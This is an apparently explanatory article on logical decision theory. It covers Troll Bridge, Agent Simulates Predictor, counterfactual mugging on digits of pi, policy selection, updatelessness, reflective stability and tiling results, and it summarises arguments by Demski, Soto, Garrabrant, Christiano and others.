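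### Troll Bridge

Choosing f well doesn't help with Troll Bridge, where a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses because it is exploring. In Demski's version, the agent gets 10 for crossing when it isn't exploring, 0 for crossing when it is, and 5 for staying where it is. It should cross whenever it isn't exploring, but Demski argues that it will eventually refuse.

An agent that starts out pessimistic might never learn that crossing is safe, because it crosses only when exploring and the bridge blows up every time. Starting out optimistic would avoid this problem, but according to Demski's proof sketch, even an optimistic agent ends up refusing to cross. Let Z(n) be the sentence "if the agent crosses on problem n, its payoff is 0".

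1. Suppose the inductor's deductive process has proved Z(n) by stage f(n).
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Either the best policy tells it to cross or it is exploring.
3. If n is large enough, the beliefs at stage f(n) roughly agree with what the inductor has proved. They value crossing at about 0 and staying at 5, so the best policy doesn't cross.
4. The agent must therefore be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is 0.
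5. So for all large enough n, if Z(n) has a proof by stage f(n), then Z(n) is true.
6. The agent can follow this argument. By Löb's theorem, it concludes that Z(n) is true for all large enough n.
7. From then on, the best policy doesn't cross.

Z(n) is then true because the agent crosses only when exploring, and it refuses to cross at other times because it has proved Z(n).

In ASP, a slower-growing f can keep the forecast out of the early stage on every problem. In Troll Bridge, a slower-growing f only delays the failure, because the harmful proof doesn't get longer as n grows. If the inductor finds the proof by stage 50 and f(n) is log₂ n, the proof is available at the early stage from problem 2^50 onwards. Any f that keeps growing will eventually reach the stage where the proof is found, and if f stops growing, the agent's early-stage beliefs stop improving.

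A fuller account, *Troll Bridge*, credits the results to Sam Eisenstat and gives versions for other kinds of agent. In one, the agent's probabilities respect everything it can prove, and it crosses if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for that reason. The agent becomes certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, so it refuses even if an explosion has a utility of only -0.000001 and a safe crossing has a utility of 10. An ordinary logical-inductor agent might cross successfully for a long time, then find the proof and stop, although the post omits the details.

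One reader thought the reasoning was reasonable in the version where the agent acts only on proofs. In that version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent's proof system is inconsistent. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing is a good idea. That would amount to proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The reply was that an agent should work out the consequences of an action without first assuming that taking it would be mad. A chess player who started from that assumption might reject a good move just because making it would show that she had lost her mind.

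Paul Christiano doubted the proof. He said he had not thought about it too carefully, but that the phrase "sufficiently large" and the use of Löb's theorem both needed great care. He suggested testing the argument on an inductor in which one trader starts with 90% of the wealth and trades to make the agent cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to 100% as soon as a sentence has a proof, a proof that crossing is bad would wipe out this trader at once. He conceded that if prices move towards 100% quickly but not immediately, the delay might block the argument.

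*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) followed up Christiano's suggestion and concluded that an inductor whose prices jump probably does fail. The standard inductor also appears able to fail, because of how it limits traders' losses. Once a sentence has a proof, betting on it is riskless, so the usual budget doesn't restrict the size of the bet. A small trader can then bet an enormous sum and overwhelm the wealthy one. The inductor's prices follow the proof and the agent refuses to cross, as the argument by Löb's theorem requires.

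The author then capped the number of shares a trader can buy or sell at a time. In this version, crossing safely is worth 1 and staying is worth 0.5. A wealthy "enforcer" buys shares that pay $1 if the agent crosses safely, and keeps their price above 50.5 cents. Crossing therefore still looks better than staying, so the agent crosses. Traders who bet against the enforcer sell these shares for at most 51 cents and usually have to pay out $1, so they should run out of money before the enforcer does. A proof that crossing is bad would no longer guarantee that the agent stays, so step 5 of Demski's argument fails.

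This result depends on an unproved claim about gamblers with unequal bankrolls, and on the inductor not finding proofs of explosions disproportionately often. Some polynomial-time traders can exploit the modified algorithm, so it is no longer strictly a logical inductor, but the author reports that it keeps every property that *Logical Induction* proves.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) proposes rejecting the step from "the agent proves that crossing is bad" to "the agent doesn't cross". An agent could then accept the proof and still expect a good result when it considers crossing. The proposal requires these expectations to be coherent but doesn't otherwise specify how an agent should form them. The capped inductor gives a more definite answer in this one case, but only because its designer knew that the agent ought to cross and gave the enforcer enough money to ensure that it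 did.

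## How early the policy must be fixed: bets on a digit of pi

Policy selection works in ASP only if the agent chooses its policy before it derives the forecast. ASP makes it hard to study how early the agent must choose, because making the forecast easier or harder to derive usually means changing the predictor too. A bet on a digit of pi is simpler, because the payoffs can stay the same while the digit ranges from one that takes years to calculate to one the agent already knows.

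### What paying is worth

Vladimir Nesov introduced the bet in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) by replacing the coin in counterfactual mugging with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, which is even, so the predictor asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid on an even digit.

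An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each answer a probability of one half. A policy of paying is then worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent has derived that the digit is even, it sees no chance of the $10,000, and paying just loses it $100.

Paying can look worthwhile even to an agent that is fairly confident the digit is even. If the agent assigns probability p to the digit being even, the expected value of paying is (1 − p) × $10,000 − p × $100, which is positive whenever p is below about 0.9901. At 95% confidence the agent still expects to gain $405 by paying, but at 99.5% it expects to lose $49.50.

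*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considers someone who today thinks the digit is equally likely to be even or odd, and who must write the algorithm that will face the bet later. That person would write an algorithm that pays even when it has a proof that the digit is even. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes the same conflict with a "stupid" agent that can't work out the digit and a "smart" one that finds it as obvious as 1 = 1. It seems that the stupid agent should pay and the smart one should refuse, but if the stupid agent had to write a smart agent, it would write one that pays.

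Treating odd and even as equally likely is an assumption. In *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging*, the bet is on the first digit of a number, which the agent already knows to be 2. The predictor asks for $10 if the digit is even and would have paid $9 if it were odd. At 50-50 odds, paying loses 50 cents on average. But first digits are not evenly split between odd and even. For example, about 61% of the powers of 2 begin with an odd digit, and at those odds paying gains about $1.57. So an agent that wants to choose as if it didn't know the digit also has to decide how likely it would have thought an odd digit was.

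### From hard digits to 1 + 1 = 2

Demski's policy-selection agent pays if the digit is too hard for its logical inductor to work out by stage f(n), when the agent selects its policy. To pay on easier digits, it needs an f that grows more slowly. Take problem n = 2^40, and suppose that the inductor gives each fact even odds until it derives it at the stage shown. (The stages are only illustrative.)

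| Fact | Stage when derived | Policy chosen at stage 1,048,576 (√n) | Policy chosen at stage 40 (log₂ n) | Policy chosen at stage 5 (log₂ log₂ n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a digit that takes years | 10^11 | pay | pay | pay |
| a digit that takes a second | 1,000 | refuse | pay | pay |
| a digit known by heart | 10 | refuse | refuse | pay |
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Most people would pay on the first line, if they accept counterfactual mugging, and refuse on the last. It is harder to say where the answer should change in between. Someone who knows pi only to 3.14159 might want to commit today to paying on any later digit. If she drops that commitment whenever she memorises another digit, she will do worse in these bets as she learns more, just as the stronger agent does worse in ASP.

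Choosing the policy at stage 5 would keep more of her commitments, but by then the inductor has barely corrected its initial beliefs. It might assign 99.9% probability to some distant digit being even, for no good reason, and lead her to refuse a bet she should accept. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that pays on easier digits has to take "crazier possibilities" seriously and needs longer to arrive at reasonable policies.

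An agent can be made to pay even over 1 + 1 = 2 unless its policy is fixed at a stage when it is already certain of the sum. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 because 1 + 1 is 2 and says that it would have paid a prize had the sum been anything else. If the agent gives this alternative a one-in-a-billion chance when its policy is fixed, it refuses if the prize is $10,000 but pays if the prize is more than about $100 billion. If prizes have no upper limit, then at any level of confidence short of certainty, some prize is large enough to make the agent pay.

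Choosing earlier can also make the agent refuse good bets. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes an agent whose prior gives some probability to being born in a world of lizards, who reward anyone whose policy is to update on everything. Suppose that probability is 1% and the reward is $1,000,000. Refusing on Earth then has an expected value of $10,000 to the early stage, while agreeing to pay has an expected value of only about $4,900. The agent therefore refuses, no matter how long it has lived on Earth or how sure it has become that there are no lizards.

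### Letting a still earlier stage choose

In a comment on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Richard Ngo asked why the agent couldn't use an even earlier stage, f(f(n)), to choose how to use stage f(n). With f(n) = log₂ n and n = 2^40, the agent would use stage 5 to choose how to select a policy at stage 40, and that policy would determine how it uses its beliefs at stage 2^40.

Demski replied that it would be better in principle to respect human intuitions when deciding which facts an agent should be updateless about. An AI that ignores too much could give up control to beings we don't think exist, while one that ignores too little could miss chances to cooperate.

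Martín Soto, who makes a wider case against updatelessness in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, agreed that extra levels can help in particular cases, since each one gives the agent another chance to avoid a harmful fact. But the earliest stage then knows even less and makes more silly decisions, and the question of how fast f should grow remains. Soto argued that no general solution exists, because an early stage has learned too little to be reliable and a late one has learned so much that it does harm. Choosing exactly the right stage would take either luck or prior knowledge of which facts the agent should ignore, and getting that knowledge would require thinking about those facts.

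His argument is convincing against any rule that only says how long to think before choosing a policy, because an agent may learn harmful facts before useful ones. In ASP, an agent might derive the forecast quickly but take much longer to find good evidence that the predictor is reliable. By the time it had that evidence, it would already know the forecast, and it would be too late to choose the policy.

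At a very early stage, the agent may not know its own values either. This doesn't matter in ASP, where the agent wants money throughout, but it matters if the agent knows so little that it can't tell whose decision it is making. Early versions of UDT assumed that preferences stay fixed while knowledge changes. The agent could instead learn its values as it learns other facts, and plan at the early stage for every set of values it might turn out to have.

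That plan could include some odd bargains. Suppose an agent might come to value either paperclips or lollipops, and paperclips might be easy to make and lollipops hard, or the reverse. Before it knows either fact, it could seem sensible for the agent to commit its resources to whichever goal turns out to be easier to achieve. If it later finds that it values the other goal, it would have to spend everything it has on something it doesn't value. Some people accept such trades in moderation. But if the early stage maximises expected value, it will accept every such trade that looks favourable by its prior.

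### Thinking for as long as it takes to understand the question

Another way to set the limit is to let the early stage think for a time proportional to the length of the question. The position of the trillionth digit takes 13 symbols to write, so the agent might spend about 13 seconds on that digit and about 16 on the quadrillionth. That isn't enough time to calculate either digit, so the agent pays. If the bet is on whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent knows the answer almost as soon as it has read the number, so it refuses.

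This is less arbitrary than picking f directly, since an agent can't make a sensible choice before it understands what it is choosing. It also suits agents that must cooperate with weaker ones, because a weaker partner can follow a decision that takes little more time than understanding the problem.

But the limit depends on how the predictor words the question. If it identifies the billionth digit by saying "one plus one plus one" for several years, the agent has time to calculate the digit before the predictor finishes, and so refuses to pay. The rule also doesn't fix the constant, so an agent that takes seven times as long to decide as to understand the question will pay on some digits where an agent that takes 700 times as long will not.

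A logical inductor can't readily follow this rule. An agent that consults its early beliefs about a problem it meets much later needs early prices for sentences the inductor had not yet priced. In a standard inductor, the price of each sentence can depend on the prices of all the others, so the agent can't calculate one early price in isolation. One proposed repair allows traders betting on a sentence to use only the prices of sentences of the same length or shorter, from the same day or earlier. The agent can then calculate any one early price from finitely many others.

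But a trader that bets on very long sentences has to wait a long time for its money back, so it can't correct their prices every day. Early beliefs about these sentences therefore remain unreliable, and the agent would have to consult a later stage about them.

### What the predictor has to imagine

When the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what the agent would have done had it been even. For a coin, the predictor can run the agent with the other result as its input. But an agent that calculates the digit of pi will always get the true answer, so running the agent isn't enough to show what it would have done had the digit been even.

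In Nesov's solution, the predictor edits the agent's program. Suppose the program calls a subroutine to calculate the digit and pays if the answer is even. The predictor replaces the subroutine's answer with "even" and runs the rest. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* asked how this would work for a bet on whether 0 is odd. Nesov thought the same method applied in principle, but that the edit would be much harder because knowledge of such a basic fact affects so much of the agent's thinking. The reader thought there was no objective answer to what an agent would do if 0 were odd, so the result would depend on arbitrary details of the predictor's code.

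How easy a fact is to derive doesn't determine how easy it is to edit. There is a short proof that there are infinitely many primes, but an agent that believed otherwise would have to change many of its other beliefs, because the fact is closely connected to the rest of number theory. The millionth digit of pi takes more calculation, but little else depends on it.

Wei Dai suggested how an agent could pay without imagining that mathematics is different. If its subroutine returns "even", either the digit is even, or it is odd and a predictor has edited the program. The agent can't tell which, so it pays. This is plausible for one long calculation done in one place. The agent would have to suspect a much more thorough edit to stay uncertain about a digit it can check in several ways, or about whether 1 + 1 = 2.

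The predictor could instead tell the agent that the digit is even and see whether the agent pays. According to a commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, this test gives a clear answer only if the agent takes the predictor's word. If the agent checks the digit and finds that it is odd, it will know that the predictor lied, and there is no definite answer to what it would have done after confirming that the digit was even.

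Comparing proof lengths is a more formal approach. Suppose PA needs a million symbols to prove that a digit is even. The predictor adds the false axiom "the digit is odd" and looks for a proof of what the agent does. If it finds one with only 1,000 symbols, it can treat the proved action as what the agent would have done if the digit were odd. It won't find a proof of similar length that the agent does something else, because the two proofs would contradict each other and so give a short proof that the digit is even. The test gives no answer for a statement like 1 + 1 = 2, because denying it leads to a contradiction at once. The result therefore depends on how hard the digit is to compute, and an agent could fairly object to losing $10,000 just because someone finds a shortcut for calculating pi.

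### An agent that already has the digits in its beliefs

*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* found that a powerful universal inductor can't stay uncertain about distant digits of pi. A later argument concerns what such an inductor would do if it faced the bet anyway. In this bet, the predictor pays $2 if a binary digit has one value and asks for $1 if it has the other.

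If the inductor is nearly sure that the true digit is the one with the prize, it expects a policy of paying to cost it almost nothing and earn it about $2. If it is nearly sure of the other digit, it expects the same policy to lose it about $1. So it adopts the policy only when it expects not to have to pay. It gets the prize when there is one and never gives up $1 to win a prize in a world that it knows to be impossible.

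To get the $2, however, the inductor has to pay in the situation the predictor imagines, where the predictor has changed the digit and perhaps the inductor's beliefs about it. An inductor's traders may calculate pi in many ways, some of them hard to recognise. If the predictor fails to edit most of these calculations, the imagined inductor still believes the true digit, concludes that its situation is unreal, and pays. If the predictor succeeds, the imagined inductor believes the false digit and refuses. Two agents that make the same choices could therefore get different amounts because one does its arithmetic more obscurely.

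By this argument, the bet is unfair in the sense that troubled Leong about ASP, whichever early stage is chosen. But the argument applies only to a digit that the inductor can already predict when it chooses its policy. One reader objected that the point of using a logical coin was to bet on something the agent couldn't work out in advance.

### What the predictor already knew

Another view is that the agent should ask whether the predictor knew the digit before offering the bet, and that how hard the digit is to compute doesn't matter in itself. A reader of Nesov's post noted that a predictor that already knew the 10,000th digit could reliably take money from the agent. Nesov replied that, as in the original problem, the predictor's decision to offer the bet doesn't depend on the result.

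An agent can't always be sure that the predictor committed to the bet without knowing the digit. Let q be the probability that it did, and suppose a dishonest predictor always picks an even digit and asks for $100. A policy of paying is then worth q × $4,950 − (1 − q) × $100, which is positive if q is above about 2%. So paying can be sensible even if the agent strongly suspects a trick.

On this view, if a fact is easy, the predictor probably already knew it when it made its offer. A predictor that can forecast what the agent will do could hardly have been unsure whether 1 + 1 = 2, but it might well not have known the trillionth digit of pi. This explains the intuition that paying becomes unreasonable for easy facts, without requiring a sharp limit on how easy they can be. It also fits Garrabrant's example in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, where the agent knows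 the bit from the start and still gains from a policy because the predictor doesn't know it.

A version of the bet that doesn't require imagining a false digit supports the same view. At first, neither party has the computing power to learn anything about the digit. The predictor estimates the probability that the agent will pay $1 if the digit is odd. Later, both can calculate the digit. If it is even, the predictor pays $10 with the probability it estimated, and if it is odd, the agent chooses whether to pay $1. An agent that the predictor correctly expects to pay gets 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50 on average, and one that it correctly expects to refuse gets nothing. The bet is coherent because the predictor makes an ordinary forecast before it knows the digit. The agent still needs some way to keep to its policy of paying after it calculates that the digit is odd, because the predictor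 has already made its forecast.

How much the agent should learn before choosing a policy also depends on what the predictor changes when it imagines a different outcome. Suppose a bet pays $2 if a bit is 1, provided that the agent would give up $1 if it were 0. The bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent may first look at a hint that matches it 75% of the time. Always being willing to pay is worth $0.50. Being willing only when the hint is 1 is worth 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1), or about $0.63, so the agent should look. But this assumes that the predictor keeps the hint the same when it imagines the other bit. If it changes the hint too, an agent that saw a 1 would not get the $2, because its imagined counterpart would see a 0 and refuse to pay. The agent should then choose its policy before looking.

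The agent should therefore learn everything that the predictor holds fixed and choose its policy as if it knew nothing else. In ASP the forecast varies with the agent's policy, so the agent should ignore the forecast, however easy it is to derive, but use any evidence about how the predictor works. A cutoff based only on computing time can't separate these two kinds of information. To separate them, the agent must know which facts depend on its policy, and nobody has a general method for working that out.

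### The same digit every week

Paying also becomes less appealing with repetition. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a predictor that returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same result. If the result had been different, the predictor would have brought $10,000 every week. If the first payment is worth making according to the agent's prior, so is every later one, and a UDT agent pays forever. After 100 weeks, the agent has given up $10,000 for the sake of a possibility it has long known to be false. Demski expects people to find this harder to accept when the result is a digit of pi than when it is a coin toss.

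He suggests that an agent might follow UDT with a prior that slowly catches up with what it has learned. Such an agent would eventually stop paying on any particular digit, but could keep paying on new ones. Policy selection has a similar effect if f keeps growing. With f(n) = log₂ n, an agent that derives a digit at stage 1,000 stops paying on it from problem 2^1,000 onwards. In repeated ASP this needn't do harm, because each round has a new forecast and the agent can update on the old ones after it has chosen.

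Demski also sketches a limit that depends on how much is at stake. Suppose the agent has $500 and the predictor will come five times. Demski treats the two possible results as parties to a bargain and maximises the product of the agent's final wealth in each, rather than averaging over them. Paying twice leaves $300 in one case and $20,500 in the other, for a product of 6,150,000. Paying three times gives 6,100,000, and paying all five times gives zero because the agent has nothing left if it loses. So the agent pays twice and then stops. Demski calls this analysis hand-wavy, and it doesn't explain why a party that gains nothing from the bet would agree to the bargain.

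One commenter on his essay suggests that an agent keep to its prior about physical events but update on calculations. Such an agent would still pay on a coin toss and would never have a reason to avoid thinking. But if it updates on every calculation before it chooses, it refuses to pay on even the hardest digit of pi once it has derived that digit, and it two-boxes in ASP. It could avoid these losses by committing beforehand if it anticipated the problem.

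## Whether the restraint lasts once the agent has thought further

A commitment to one-box helps only if the agent keeps it. Once it has derived the forecast, the extra $1,000 gives it a reason not to. An agent is reflectively stable if it does not want to replace its own way of deciding. Three tests show how far a given restraint meets that standard:

- Adoption: would the agent choose the restraint while it is still ignorant of the forecast?
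- Execution: would it do what the restraint requires once it knows the forecast?
- Removal: would it then get rid of the restraint if it could?

An agent that sticks to its plans may still want to change how it makes decisions. Philosophers call an agent sophisticated if it predicts its own later choices and plans only what it will do. A sophisticated agent that expects to derive the forecast and two-box never plans to one-box, so it never breaks a plan, but it might still rewrite itself into a one-boxer if it had the chance. Wei Dai made this point about counterfactual mugging, where a sophisticated agent refuses to pay but would, before the coin toss, turn itself into an agent that pays.

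### Applying the tests

An agent's designer normally sets the cap on its proof search. A proof-based agent would adopt a cap itself only if it could prove in time that stopping early leads to a better outcome, which is probably too hard for it. The cap works by keeping the agent from learning the forecast, so the execution test applies only if the agent learns the forecast some other way. If a bystander gives it a short proof that the opaque box is full, the agent still takes the action with the best proven payoff, which is to take both boxes.

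A weak successor that still runs UDT has the same problem, since it one-boxes only until someone tells it the forecast. A successor that just returns "one-box" passes the execution test because it never compares options, which also means it can't consider removing the restraint.

With policy selection, the agent picks "always one-box" at an early stage and derives the predictor's forecast at a later one, but the policy still determines its action. The result of the removal test depends on how the agent decides whether to remove the restraint. If removal is just another action, the policy governs it, and "always one-box" gives the agent no reason to remove the restraint. If the agent decides using its later beliefs, it values removal at $1,000 and goes ahead.

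| Restraint | Adopted while ignorant? | Carried out once informed? | Removed once informed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cap on proof search | only if the agent can show in time that stopping pays | no | yes |
| weak successor that runs UDT | yes, if the agent acts before deriving the forecast | no | yes |
| weak successor that returns "one-box" | yes, on the same condition | yes | no, it can't consider it |
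| policy selection | yes, if the early stage comes before the forecast | yes | no if the policy decides, yes if later beliefs do |

The early stage has good reason to settle the question of removal in advance. Suppose the agent will remove its restraint with probability d, and the predictor always foresees whether it will. The agent's average payoff is then

$1,000,000 − d × $999,000,

so each percentage point of d costs it $9,990. A policy worth adopting should therefore also cover offers to abandon the policy.

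When the informed agent still one-boxes in these cases, its updated beliefs do not control the choice.

### Handing control to a smarter self

Scott Garrabrant argues in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) that an agent has difficulty keeping control over its later self when the later self reasons better. Robust delegation is the problem of how a limited agent can get a more powerful one to do what it wants. Usually the limited agent is a human and the powerful one is an AI, but here they are earlier and later versions of the same agent.

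An agent that is updateless only about observations faces an easy version of the problem. In the standard models, it is logically omniscient from the start, so its reasoning never improves. It can work out a complete policy at the beginning, understanding everything its later selves will do, and they only have to look up the right entry.

An agent that is updateless about logic will have later selves that know more mathematics than it does, and it can't list a response to everything they might derive. Even if their beliefs covered only 100 sentences, each with a probability rounded to the nearest 10%, there would be 11^100 possible sets of beliefs, or about 10^104. The agent therefore has to choose a program and rely on it to handle thoughts the agent can't yet have. In Garrabrant's terms, the agent defers to a more powerful agent that it does not understand.

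He concludes that a reflectively stable agent needs a single centre of control that lasts through all its stages. The centre must be simple enough for the early self to follow, and the late self must use all its extra power to serve it. Martín Soto reaches a stricter conclusion in *Brain-dump on Updatelessness and real agents*. He writes that an agent that maximises expected value in effect commits to a whole policy when it builds a successor, and that the successor will be identical to the agent only if the agent decides by its current prior and keeps that prior forever.

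ASP requires little delegation, because the early self fully understands "always one-box". Delegation becomes difficult when the best response depends on ideas the early self lacks. A logical inductor's trust in its later beliefs helps only partly, because it is trust in their accuracy. In ASP, the later beliefs about the forecast are accurate, but the early self still doesn't want them to determine the choice.

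### A policy that further thought can't improve

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* considers whether a policy-selection agent would want to replace its policy. To pose the question, Demski lets the agent select one policy for a whole series of decisions. At step i the policy receives observations O(n, i), which can include the inductor's latest beliefs, and returns an action:

A(n, i) = policy_n(O(n, i)).

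Demski thinks someone could probably prove a consistency result. Suppose policy p would choose to replace itself with policy q, which runs about as fast. Then p can look up what the inductor believes q would do and do that itself, so the replacement is unnecessary. The proof would probably need a limit on how long policies may run. Demski also excludes replacements that only make the code more efficient, and cases where someone offers a large reward for self-modification.

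Demski adds that such a result might not be very satisfying, because the policy is locked in. A clever policy might consider what other policies would do and copy the better ones, but "always one-box" doesn't. He would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use and remain consistent, but he doubts that policy selection can provide this.

ASP ends with the choice of boxes, so it doesn't show what an agent could later lose by locking in its policy. According to a comment under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, problems like ASP have no later steps in which the chosen procedure could benefit from becoming stronger. Suppose instead that the agent fixes "always one-box" for 1,000 rounds, and after ten rounds it discovers that the predictor has broken down and now fills the opaque box every time. By keeping to its policy, it forgoes $1,000 in each of the remaining 990 rounds,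 or $990,000 in total. When it fixed the policy, the agent could have made an exception for a broken predictor if it had thought of one, but it couldn't have made exceptions for possibilities it had no concept of.

*Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference page for a series of posts begun in 2023, describes a compromise in which the agent allows some changes to its probabilities without fully updating on evidence. Such an agent might revise its prior when it first conceives of a broken predictor but not when it derives a forecast. The agent would still need a way to tell which discoveries should change the prior.

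### What the stability theorems cover

In August 2024, Demski wrote in the same defence of open-minded UDT that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT is reflectively consistent. By March 2025, he and colleagues had sketched several such theorems. In their terms, an agent at one moment (the trustor) trusts an agent at another moment (the trustee) if the trustor would not prefer to modify the trustee, given the opportunity. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier moments of the agent trust later ones. CDT fails this condition in Newcomb's problem.

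Their theorem for UDT1.1 rests on a fairness assumption, which is that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected payoff. The proof is short:

1. Take any policy that involves self-modification, such as installing a rule today that makes the agent one-box tomorrow.
2. Another policy produces the same outward behaviour without any modification. The agent goes through the motions of installing the rule, then one-boxes tomorrow anyway.
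3. By the fairness assumption, the two policies have the same expected payoff.
4. So UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying. UDT1.1 makes every choice in one enormous calculation, so the agent never has to trust a later self whose choices it doesn't yet know. They also prove a theorem for UDT1, which makes its choices separately, but the proof assumes that the agent's estimate of how well it will choose is at least as high as it would be if the agent already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

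An agent that is uncertain about mathematics usually lacks such knowledge, and Demski and Soto offer only conjectures about agents of this kind. They built an earlier version of UDT on logical induction, but by their account it was not very good and led to no tiling theorem. *Seeking Collaborators*, which sets out Demski's research plans, mentions a limited result by Sam Eisenstat for a decision theory based on logical induction.

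*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unreviewed manuscript, claims to extend the UDT1 theorem to agents that are not logically omniscient. It allows the agent's estimates of its later choices to fall short, as long as the average shortfall goes to zero as the agent learns. Even if the proof is correct, this is a weak guarantee for an agent that meets a predictor once, because the average can go to zero even if shortfalls keep occurring forever, for example in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

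Tiling, which concerns whether an earlier self would rewrite a later one, also differs from the removal test, which concerns whether a later self would undo what an earlier one set up. For a UDT agent with a fixed prior, the two questions have the same answer because both selves judge by that prior. The answers can differ once the later self judges by its own beliefs.

Demski has since turned to agents that do update. According to his profile at MATS, a research mentoring programme, he now gives lower priority to perfecting decision theory and studies when one logical inductor should trust another.

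### The dispute over learning and restraint

In a February 2024 essay against relying on updatelessness, Soto argues that no agent can fully benefit both from learning and from not reacting to what it learns. An agent that lets its choices depend on a digit of pi can use the digit wherever that helps, but it does worse in bets like counterfactual mugging. An agent that ignores the digit does better in those bets but can't use the digit where it would help. This trade-off applies to every fact an agent might learn.

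Soto objects to the suggestion that the agent learn everything and then decide which facts to use, because that decision either depends on what the agent has learned or doesn't. If it does, an agent in ASP that has read the forecast will find that ignoring it costs $1,000. If an earlier stage made the decision, the agent is simply being updateless, with all the risks of relying on a stage that knew very little.

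Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose timeless decision theory prompted Dai to develop UDT, objected that updateless agents never need to stay ignorant, because they respond to new information as their past selves would have wanted. The only exception he allowed was a "perverse" agent that might punish them specifically for knowing something, and he held that such an agent would lose out by doing so.

Soto agreed that updateless agents don't refuse to learn. His point was that their prior has to determine in advance which facts may affect their choices, and that no rule for doing this works for every prior. The game of Chicken shows how this can go wrong. Suppose, with payoffs chosen only for illustration, that going straight is worth 10 if the other driver swerves and −100 if neither does, while swerving is worth 0. An agent starts out 95% confident that the other driver will give way to anyone who has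 committed to going straight. Committing immediately is then worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

Waiting to learn more looks worse, because the other driver can exploit an agent that waits and then responds. If both drivers start with this prior, both commit and each loses 100, although each chose the best action under its prior.

Yudkowsky is right that learning can't make an updateless agent do worse by the standards of its prior, at least when nobody punishes knowledge. But the agent can still crash in Chicken, because its prior can be badly wrong about other agents. Soto's objection therefore holds, though it applies less to ASP than to bargaining. He grants that an agent can have both benefits if it knows exactly how a fact will be useful. For example, if the only use for a digit of pi is to answer a quiz question, the agent can commit to calculating it for the quiz and then forgetting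 it. ASP is close to this case, because the agent can know in advance that the forecast will mislead it in just one decision.

*Two Types of Updatelessness* also treats such cases as easier. It suggests that a mechanism might offer good general guarantees when the agent receives the whole benefit, and that only the other cases need messy compromises such as policy selection.

In the later essay *Coherent Care*, Demski defends UDT but grants that it has a real drawback. CDT and EDT can work from the agent's beliefs at the moment of choice, but UDT also needs a prior, and its supporters still have to explain which mathematical truths that prior should contain. Demski argues that an agent's choices shouldn't work against each other. One test Demski considers is whether another way of deciding would be better as judged from at least one of the agent's decision points and worse from none.

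This test doesn't settle what to do in ASP if we count both the early stage and the informed stage as decision points. One-boxing is better than two-boxing by the early stage's beliefs, but worse by the beliefs of a stage that has derived the forecast. Demski regards the test as only one possible way to make the principle precise.

### Whether Drescher's predictor punishes knowledge

ASP falls under Yudkowsky's exception if its predictor is a perverse punisher. We can check whether it is one by holding an agent's behaviour fixed and changing only what the agent knows. A punisher pays an informed one-boxer less than an uninformed one. One example is a predictor that leaves the box empty for every machine fast enough to simulate it.

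Drescher's predictor considers a program's computing power only to forecast its choice, and it fills the box for a powerful program if it can see that the program will one-box, so it doesn't punish knowledge. Unlike Yudkowsky's punisher, it also gives up nothing by leaving the box empty.

A crude predictor can have the same effect as a punisher, even if it has no rule against knowledge. Suppose that 99% of the fast machines it meets two-box and that it can't recognise the exceptions. If it leaves the box empty for every fast machine, it will be right 99% of the time, and a fast one-boxer will get nothing.

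*Coherent Care* excludes some of these cases by definition. A decision problem may query the agent's decision procedure about any situation but may not read its source code, so a predictor that checks processor speed isn't allowed. Drescher's predictor is a borderline case, because it is too slow to run the query and has to reason about the agent's design instead. ASP can satisfy the definition only if this reasoning gives the same answer as the query would.

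### A predictor that learns from past choices

If the agent meets the same slow predictor repeatedly, its choices may affect later forecasts. Demski asked Vanessa Kosoy, who develops mathematical theories of learning agents, what her agents would do in this case. She said they would learn to one-box if the predictor learns from their past choices, and to two-box if it only analyses their source code.

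The simplest learning predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice. Let γ be the value today of a dollar received next round. Two-boxing now gains $1,000 and empties the next box, so one-boxing is better when

γ × $1,000,000 > $1,000,

or whenever γ is above 0.001. A slower learner requires more patience. Suppose the predictor puts in $10,000 for each time the agent one-boxed in the last 100 rounds. Two-boxing once then costs $10,000 in each of the next 100 rounds, and one-boxing is better if γ is above about 0.09.

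The agent can simulate this predictor completely before every choice. It knows that the box is full and leaves the $1,000 behind so that later boxes will be full. It therefore has no restraint that further thought could remove, and a patient CDT agent would do the same. But this is no longer Drescher's problem, because here one-boxing causes later boxes to be full.

A predictor that reads only the source code gives the agent no such incentive. If the predictor has concluded that the agent two-boxes, the agent will find the box empty every time it occasionally tries one-boxing, and will learn that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Kosoy doubted that this problem was fair, because the weakest possible predictor is a single line of code that always returns "defect", much like the rock with "two-box" written on it.

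Demski brought up an agent that cares very little about later rounds. Kosoy thought that such an agent should two-box, since it prefers $1,000 now to a fuller box later. Demski replied that impatience doesn't explain the loss if the predictor has already learned from similar problems and predicts correctly in the first round. An agent disposed to one-box would then have earned more in that round.

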